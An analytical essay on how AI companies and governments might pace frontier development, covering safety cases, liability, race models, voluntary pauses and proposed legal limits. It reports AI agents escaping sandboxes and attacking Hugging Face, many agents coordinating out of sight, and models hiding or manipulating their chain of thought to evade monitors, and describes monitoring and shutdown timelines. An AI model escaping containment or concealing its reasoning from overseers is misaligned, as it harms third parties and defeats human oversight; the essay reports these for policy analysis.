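Companies that prefer to answer for their own models can respond by checking them earlier, as OpenAI has partly done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company has also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems.

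At about the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, OpenAI set out how to make a safety case for a training run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries, which use it to justify deploying a system. In a safety case for a training run, the developer must instead argue that it can contain a model that is not yet finished.

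Such a case might rest on the claims that agents can't reach the internet, that monitoring will detect it if they do, and that staff can then stop them in time. OpenAI has some evidence for each claim. It continuously attacks its own sandboxes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), in August it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern, and expected staff to pause the work if they could not dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes. It has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

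An hour is far better than the 11 days that passed in July between the first message and the alert that led OpenAI to act. It may still be too long, because more than 50 agents gathered and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours in July. The September escape supports both views of OpenAI's reforms, because the isolation failed again but the consequences were small and OpenAI halted the work.

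Earlier checks would cover prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face, and would apply when safeguards are weakest. They are the right response to accidents in training and testing, and a company can adopt them without waiting for others. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks it would be far better than the practice at the time if fully implemented.

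The company still has to judge its own case and can judge it badly. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) examined the argument with access to non-public material and, in its original review, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR did not show that the risk was high. But a structured argument can look complete and still have weak evidence at the most important point, and in this case it took an outsider with privileged access to identify the weakness.

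In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to address misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. A periodic review could cover prototypes, weak security and the combined effect of many agents, which may each belong to a different team. It could also have connected what one OpenAI team saw in May with what another found in July.

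None of these checks limits the pace of progress. Reviewers might approve an honest safety case for each model before training and again before internal use, and the company might then use that model to build the next one faster. Reviewers would have less time for each case while the models became harder to assess. A company could lengthen its reviews as its models improve, but its rivals would not have to.

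## Will a company hold back an unsafe model while its rivals carry on?

Zuckerberg and Huang think a company will hold back an unsafe model even if its rivals carry on, because customers would leave and courts would make it pay damages if it released the model. Both incentives are real, but their strength depends on how much of the harm the company would have to pay for and how much it would lose by waiting while its rivals sell.

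### Why caution might pay

Zuckerberg argues that people won't keep a personal agent they can't trust, because it reads their messages and spends their money. Mathur quotes him as writing that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" for distinguishing one agent or model from another. If Zuckerberg is right, a company that neglects safety will end up with a worse product.

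Meta's own experience partly supports him. In an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, he said that Meta had a "quite good" version of Muse months before the launch, and that holding it back was right for both Meta and users. The delay did no obvious damage. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store in September and pushed OpenAI to announce a rival product, Dots.

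But customers mostly punish faults that they can see and that hurt them. An agent that helps a customer break into a stranger's computer has done what the customer asked. In July, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had not been using them. Users also can't notice a failure that happens once in a million tasks until it happens to one of them. Meta therefore has a strong commercial reason to stop Muse from showing people other people's bank balances, but a much weaker one to stop a model from helping a terrorist.

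Huang, who sees safety as an engineering problem, relies on the market too. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Huang's view that people can control AI systems because they build them, and that market pressure will hold companies to account. Zuckerberg said he agreed. NDTV Profit's *'This Is My First Day Of Work'* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November, during a national-security controversy over his private life, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later.

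He may be right that engineers can make AI safe, but the dispute is over whether a company will give them the time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as a warning, saying that pressure to catch up with Airbus pushed Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and that people died as a result. The article gives no evidence about Boeing's motives, so the example is weak support. But if its account is right, competition led an experienced engineering company to neglect safety even though its customers cared a great deal about crashes.

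### Who pays for the harm?

Suppose a company could earn $2 billion more by releasing a model now than by waiting until it is safe, but the early release carries an expected harm of $10 billion. (Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.) Society would be better off if the company waited. But a company that bears only 10% of the harm expects to pay $1 billion, so it comes out ahead and releases the model. It would hold the model back if it bore more than 20% of the harm, because it would then expect to pay more than the $2 billion it gained.

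These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't enough for Zuckerberg to say that companies are liable. In practice, they may be liable for only a share of the harm, and that share may be smallest for the worst disasters.

If the $10 billion comes from a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, a company worth $100 billion can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected bill is $1 billion, only 10% of the expected harm, so it releases the model. If the same $10 billion came from thousands of small but certain accidents, the company could pay for all of them, and it would hold the model back. The leading companies can pay for a lot. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the disasters that worry Amodei could cost far more.

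In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified two conditions that weaken liability and strengthen the case for safety rules set in advance. One is that the company can't pay for all the harm it might do. The other is that it may escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread too thinly for any victim to find suing worthwhile, years have passed, or nobody can prove who caused the harm.

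AI can easily meet both conditions. If a million people each lose $50 because an agent handled their accounts badly, few will hire a lawyer, though a class action may help. If a criminal used three companies' models to plan an attack, the victims would have to show which model made a difference. If a company could pay for half the harm and victims could successfully sue it 40% of the time, it would bear 20% of the harm, which is the dividing line in the example.

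Shavell also gave two reasons to prefer liability. Companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and courts act only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. The first reason has some force in AI, since OpenAI's staff know far more about Astra than any official could. Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation.

In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety. He wants to keep the present principle that companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and to add regulation to it. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees that liability is not enough because "the incentives do not line up".

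The legal standard of reasonable care has a weakness in a race, because courts often compare a company's precautions with those of its industry. If every leading company hurries, each one looks less negligent, although a court can still decide that the whole industry was careless.

Rivals also affect the calculation directly. Suppose customers who switch to a competitor during the delay never come back, so that releasing now is worth $4 billion more than waiting, instead of $2 billion. The dividing line rises from 20% to 40%, and the company that bears 30% of the harm now releases the model. Zuckerberg's argument about customers works in the other direction. If the model's faults would drive away enough users to cut the gain to $500 million, even the company that bears 10% of the harm would wait. So his argument is strongest for faults that customers would notice quickly, in products they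 would return to after a delay.

### Can a careful company pull the others up?

Amodei has long had a more hopeful account of competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting competition spread it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His best example is recruitment. He asks people who take a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

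There is evidence that practices spread this way. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and that other leading companies followed with their own versions. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do something similar.

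However, these practices are a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a leading model. A company can publish a policy or give some outsiders desks and access to its systems without falling behind its rivals. It may be much less willing to copy a rival's delay, because it could overtake that rival by carrying on.

Amodei also acknowledges that a company can do more to improve others' practices when it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he regards even its best practices as "woefully inadequate". He points out that, by Amodei's account, a company doesn't have to lead to set an example.

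Even Amodei doesn't expect setting an example to be enough. In June 2025 he argued that companies' incentive to be open about safety might change as their models became more powerful, so the law might have to require openness, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. By November 2026 he was saying that only law could ensure that companies widely comply with the measures he wants, as quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

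### How a race can make companies less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each chooses a level of safety from 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, to 1, which makes its AI completely safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

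A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. The team behind can still win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and its AI is then safe with a probability of about *s* − *d*, which is also its expected score. If it accepts defeat, its expected score is (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will cut corners to win whenever

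*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to *d*/*e* without tempting the other team to overtake it. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25 while the lead stays at 0.2, the chance falls to 20%.

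The model is too simple for these percentages to be read as forecasts. It has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas real companies release many AI models and share the market. But it shows that a team that wants safety and fears disaster can still take a large risk because a rival is close behind. Extra teams can increase the risk, partly because the gap between the top two tends to be smaller when more teams compete. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, which is worrying because a small gap encourages risk-taking in the model.

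In the model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In November, OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This could help outsiders set limits, but it could also show a rival that it is close enough to catch up. By contrast, a company that knows its rivals are being careful has less to fear from being careful itself.

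So it matters what kind of race the companies are in. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back an unsafe model or release it. The table shows one company's score for each outcome, and the other company's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Both hold back | It releases, rival holds back | Both release | It holds back, rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
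| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, though both would prefer that neither did. Promises don't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise. In the assurance game, a company prefers to hold back if its rival will, so it only needs to be confident enough that the rival will. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

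That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. Five companies lead the field, so each has four rivals. If a company thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is slightly too low if a release by any one of them would leave the company with 0.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then working with OpenAI, list five factors that would make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain if everyone does, a large shared loss if nobody does, a small advantage from defecting, and a small loss from being the only one to cooperate. In the example, if holding back alone scored 1 instead of 0, a company in the assurance game would need only 50% confidence that its rival would also hold back. Liability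 or a fine that takes more than 1 point from a company that releases alone would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

The companies' own statements fit the assurance game better. Amodei and Altman have both said they want everyone to slow down. OpenAI argues that careful companies would be at a disadvantage without shared standards, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The same article quotes OpenAI as preferring an industry in which many companies can succeed to a race with one winner. In the Armstrong model, that would mean less enmity. But these statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to hold back and would have good reason to say so.

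Even if all five companies meant well, they could make mistakes. When each company decides for itself, an unsafe model will be released if even the most optimistic company judges it to be safe. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

### What the companies have actually done

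The record for 2026 contains more voluntary restraint than a pure prisoner's dilemma would predict.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Release of the Muse agent | Several months, until September | OpenAI unveiled Dots after Muse came out |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks; one large run until 28 August | Anthropic also paused some training |
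| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, as disclosed on 31 August | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, beginning in September | Anthropic released a new model on 28 September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Meta released Muse Wonder in October |
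| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

Some of these decisions took staff away from other work. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack and reassigned the engineers to secure its systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

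Anthropic's pretraining delay is the strongest case in the table. The company says it wasn't responding to an incident and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. If its lead over the next US company were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic will lose less ground than that, because it is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay.

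Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The rise does not show that the market rewarded caution, because the delay was already partly public and the essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that this passage attracted attention as shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

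Apart from those for Muse and GPT-6.1 Astra, the pauses in the table lasted only 11 days to about two months, and the problems that most need new science could take much longer to solve. Several pauses came after an accident had already embarrassed the company. The evidence for all of them comes largely from the companies themselves. The companies may also have held back other models without telling anyone, so the table could understate their restraint.

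Rivals generally carried on. August was a partial exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training at around the same time, but each was responding to misbehaviour by its own agents. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

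Google may be the clearest example of a company carrying on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site, so the count needs confirmation. If it's correct, Google released four frontier models in about five weeks, soon after Hassabis had supported Amodei's call for pacing. This wouldn't show that any of them was unsafe, but a company deciding whether to delay its own model has to reckon with a rival releasing models that quickly.

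### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written commitments show how they expect competition to affect them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Amodei is right about how close the leading companies are, Anthropic might rarely have such a lead.

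A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the careful company may lose its influence over them. But every company can make the same argument, so it could justify all of them in carrying on with models they each consider unsafe. Anyone who makes this argument also accepts the main point of the July letter, that one company can't be expected to hold back for long on its own.

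Anthropic had weakened a promise before. In 2023 it committed to define the safeguards for its fourth risk level before it reached the third. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete noted that the original commitment had also required specific warning tests. A company is entitled to revise its policy as it learns more, but outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

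In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. The clause is also hard to reconcile with Altman's insistence at Dreamforce, quoted by Formosa Deportiva, that a company's own commitment to safety should have "no qualifier".

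A written pledge is an imperfect guide to what a company will do, since the company may break it or may hold back without one. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. This supports Zuckerberg's view that companies can do the right thing without a rule. But Anthropic's competitors couldn't have predicted the delay from its policy, and in an assurance game much of the value of a promise is that it lets others predict what you will do.

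Meta has meanwhile become a much more important rival. On 12 October it released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* reports that the larger model scored 56 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, second only to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Forlini reports that another firm, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says the company trained and evaluated the models under its own safety framework and will publish a full report with additional safety evaluations "soon". Meta therefore put a model with leading cyber abilities on sale before the public could read the full safety evidence.

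Even without Meta, a slowdown by the other four companies would mean fewer dangerous models and more people working on safety. Forlini therefore goes a little too far in arguing that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, and that Meta's refusal could mean no slowdown at all. But the four would be watching Meta, and *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company had already begun work on larger models. The four would lose more with each month of restraint, and would probably become unwilling to continue.

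Meta's new position also makes it a better test of Zuckerberg's argument. When he held Muse back, Meta was still behind the frontier, and the delay affected a consumer product that sold well anyway. If Meta delayed its next frontier model by several months, it could lose the place it has just spent tens of billions of dollars to win. If it found a serious fault in that model and held it back while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing theirs, that would be far stronger evidence than Muse that companies will hold back unsafe models.

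## What collective limits have been proposed, and how would each work?

Proposals for collective limits range from a shared testing body, which would not limit the pace of development, to a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities). The table lists the main proposals roughly in order of how much development they would prevent.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What it forbids | Who decides |
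|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A company wants to release a model | Releasing a model that fails, if the body's decisions are binding | The body |
| Amodei's waiting period | A company trains a much more capable model | Using it to build its successors for 60 to 90 days | A law sets the wait and an agency can extend it |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model reaches a threshold without matching gains in safety | Training or deploying it | A government agency |
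| OpenAI's thresholds and ceiling | A model approaches a limit that the companies have agreed | Going further without proof of sufficient safeguards | The companies, by agreement |
| Cap on computing power | A planned training run exceeds a set size | The run | Lawmakers or an agency |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Any advanced AI development | Advanced development until federal rules exist, and superintelligence permanently | Congress |

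The proposals would fall in a different order if ranked by legal force. Amodei and the supporters of a ban want laws, while OpenAI describes standards that companies would agree on among themselves.

### A shared body that tests before release

Demis Hassabis has proposed the mildest of these limits, an outside standards body that would test frontier models before release. That body would judge whether a model was safe enough, instead of the company that hopes to sell it.

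A shared tester would also reduce the risk of having several companies each judge their own models. In the earlier example, five companies each had a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, so there was a 41% chance that at least one would release one. A single tester with the same error rate would cut that to 10%, although one mistake would let all five models through.

The body could stop a release only if a law gave it that power or the companies promised to obey it. Otherwise it would be in the same position as the UK's AI Security Institute, which could only report what Astra did in its simulation.

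A check at release also does little to limit the pace of development, because the company can keep using the model internally while it waits for approval. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a scenario in which companies test models for longer before releasing them. It concludes that this "isn't pacing", because capabilities grow at the same rate, but says US regulation may be moving towards this approach.

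The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would go a little further. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use. It would also give the government an emergency power to shut systems down, and create a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. Mowshowitz, taking a first look at the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, calls it a real attempt but notes that it doesn't require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. He also worries that enforcement would fall to a single official in the Commerce Department. Because the bill would permanently override state laws, nobody else could act if that official chose not to.

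### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei's outline of 30 November would give regulators power over a model long before its release. Spanish-language technology site Diario TI sets out his five principles in some detail:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
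2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
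4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond one without matching improvements in safety and security.

The rules would apply only to frontier companies. In June, Anthropic had suggested one way to identify them, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its framework would cover a developer that trained a model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small start-up would be exempt even if it rented enough computers for one large training run.

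The June framework already included mandatory outside testing and the power to block a model. Amodei compared this to aviation, where an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers. The comparison doesn't cover the waiting period or the pacing thresholds, because aviation inspectors don't limit how quickly manufacturers may design better aircraft.

The fifth principle would keep the kind of thresholds companies already use but take away their control over them. Anthropic can currently change its own thresholds, such as CB-2 for biological weapons. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency would set the thresholds for every company, and a company that thought one was in the wrong place would have to persuade the agency to move it.

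However, Diario TI notes that the essay suggests no values for these thresholds. A matching improvement in safety is also hard to define. Suppose a company's new model is twice as good at breaking into computers, and its new filters stop 99% of attempts to misuse it instead of 98%. That halves the share of attempts that get through. Whether this offsets the greater danger depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how much harm each success does, and the agency would have to estimate both.

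Much of the strength of Amodei's principle would depend on how the agency handled doubt, since the principle is compatible with demanding either strong or weak evidence. If the agency demanded strong evidence, nobody might be able to supply it for a model that recognises tests, and the threshold would become a pause. The threshold might not delay anyone if the agency accepted weak evidence.

Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Charlie Bullock, the senior policy director at LawAI, says this conflicts with Anthropic's recent lobbying (Common Dreams, 2026). Bullock calls Amodei's essay very good, but he points out that the only federal bill the company has supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says a law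 based on his principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong legislation anyway, and says this would be easy to test by writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

### How long must a new model wait before it helps build the next one?

The waiting period is the most specific of Amodei's limits on pace. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human taking part. He doesn't object to AI helping human developers, which is already normal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that models can't yet build their successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future".

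His proposed law would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could use the new model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

To see what this would cost, suppose that the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old model does. During a wait of *W* days, the company keeps using the old model and completes *W* days of research at the old speed. With the new model, it could have done the same research in *W*/*k* days. The wait therefore delays its progress by

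*W* − *W*/*k* = *W* × (1 − 1/*k*).

A 90-day wait delays research by 30 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast (*k* = 1.5), and by 60 days if it makes research three times as fast (*k* = 3).

| Length of wait | Delay if research is 1.5 times as fast | Delay if research is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 5 days | About 9 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days |

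A waiting period slows a company more when the new model is more useful, which is desirable in a limit on pace. But the setback can't be longer than the wait itself, because the company keeps working with its old model in the meantime.

That makes a fixed wait a fairly weak limit on pace. Suppose a company would need 180 days to build its next model using the old one, or 120 days using a new one that works 1.5 times as fast. With a 90-day wait, it does half the work with the old model in 90 days and the other half with the new one in 60, for a total of 150 days. That is slower than the 120 days it would need with no wait, but still faster than the 180 days it would need with the old model alone. With a 14-day wait, it would finish in about 125 days.

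Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, objects in Common Dreams that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". This seems right about a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days. The agency's power to extend the wait is a stronger limit. If the law set no maximum, an unsatisfied agency could keep a model out of capability research indefinitely.

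Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which Amodei admits is far shorter than the one he wants in law. The company calls its voluntary measures experiments and may lengthen this one. Two weeks could still be useful if staff found a serious fault before the new model had written much of its successor's code. A legal wait could be longer because it would also delay a company's rivals.

The trigger for a legal wait needs a careful definition. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the proposed wait applies to a "much more capable" model. A company could try to avoid it by training several models in succession, each only slightly better than the last. Anthropic's 14-day rule would be harder to avoid this way because it applies to any model that advances the frontier.

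The exemption for safety work could create another loophole. Finding a better way to make a model follow instructions is alignment research, but it also makes the model more useful to the people who build its successor. Officials could allow such work and still forbid using the new model to design training methods or run experiments to improve capabilities. They would often have to decide whether a project was safety or capabilities work, perhaps with help from evaluators inside the company.

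A waiting period at least partly answers an objection to Amodei's September essay. He compared a speed limit on self-improvement to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way a satellite can count missiles. A waiting period would instead forbid certain work until a set date. Inspectors would still have to see what a company's models were doing, but they wouldn't have to calculate how fast the company was improving them.

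Some people who take the risk seriously would prepare a limit without imposing one yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan argue that slowing AI shouldn't be taken lightly. They want the government to take steps now that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated but would let it act if automated research became dangerous. The July letter asked for something similar. If automation arrives quickly, however, officials may have only a few months to decide that a limit is needed.

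### OpenAI's thresholds and its limit on superintelligence

As early as 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an agreement to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. It also suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would limit AI's level of capability rather than its yearly growth. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The first would require developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The second would limit how capable superintelligence could become relative to people, though that limit could rise over time.

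A company that proves its safeguards are good enough at one threshold can continue to the next. The limit relative to people, however, would apply even to a company whose model was perfectly aligned. In its post, quoted by Mint, OpenAI argues that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If a trustworthy AI recommended a new economic policy for reasons that no person could follow, people could accept or reject the advice but couldn't judge it independently, and if they always accepted it they would no longer really be deciding.

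OpenAI says the limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as human abilities grow. The second condition presumably means that people with better education and tools could oversee more capable systems. But some of those tools would be AI, and it isn't obvious whether relying on one AI to explain another makes a person better able to oversee it. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

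OpenAI wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability. Pachocki's essay of 22 November suggests that developers might, for example, have to find a successor to the present method of monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* explains why he thinks the present method is failing. Models increasingly mix their private reasoning with communication that the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

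Pachocki expects AI to help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If he is right, companies could need the new monitoring method within months, and his proposal would require them to stop at the limit until they had it.

OpenAI doesn't say who would make developers stop. Constantin notes that it also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Amodei's plan names an agency for most of these jobs, while OpenAI's gives government no specific role. An agreement among competitors to limit their products could also break antitrust law, so Amodei's September essay asked for a waiver. OpenAI has described what a standard should achieve, but the companies would still have to negotiate nearly all of the standard itself.

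### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Companies can't obey a common capability limit unless they measure capability the same way. Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. If those were *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

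perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

The notes *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* work through a three-word example. Suppose a model gives the words in "the dog barks" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms are about −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609, which add up to −3.507. Dividing by 3 and changing the sign gives 1.169, so the perplexity is exp(1.169), or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

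OpenAI reports the figure before the last step (1.169 in this example), which researchers call log-perplexity or loss. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the values Pachocki published. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, readers can convert these values into perplexity and into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token.

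| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

These differences look tiny, but GPT-3.5 is far less capable in practice than a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Predicting the next line of a difficult program or proof requires working out something about what the program does or why the proof works. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress on this kind of prediction.

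A limit would be a score that no company's model would be allowed to go below, since lower scores mean better prediction. If OpenAI's forecast is right, a cautious first limit would be somewhat above 0.70. Pachocki did not set a figure or a date.

Perplexity has a practical advantage over most capability tests because developers can track it during pretraining. They could see that a model was approaching a limit and stop the run before the model had used a tool or worked inside the company. They usually find out whether a model can break into a browser only after they have built the model.

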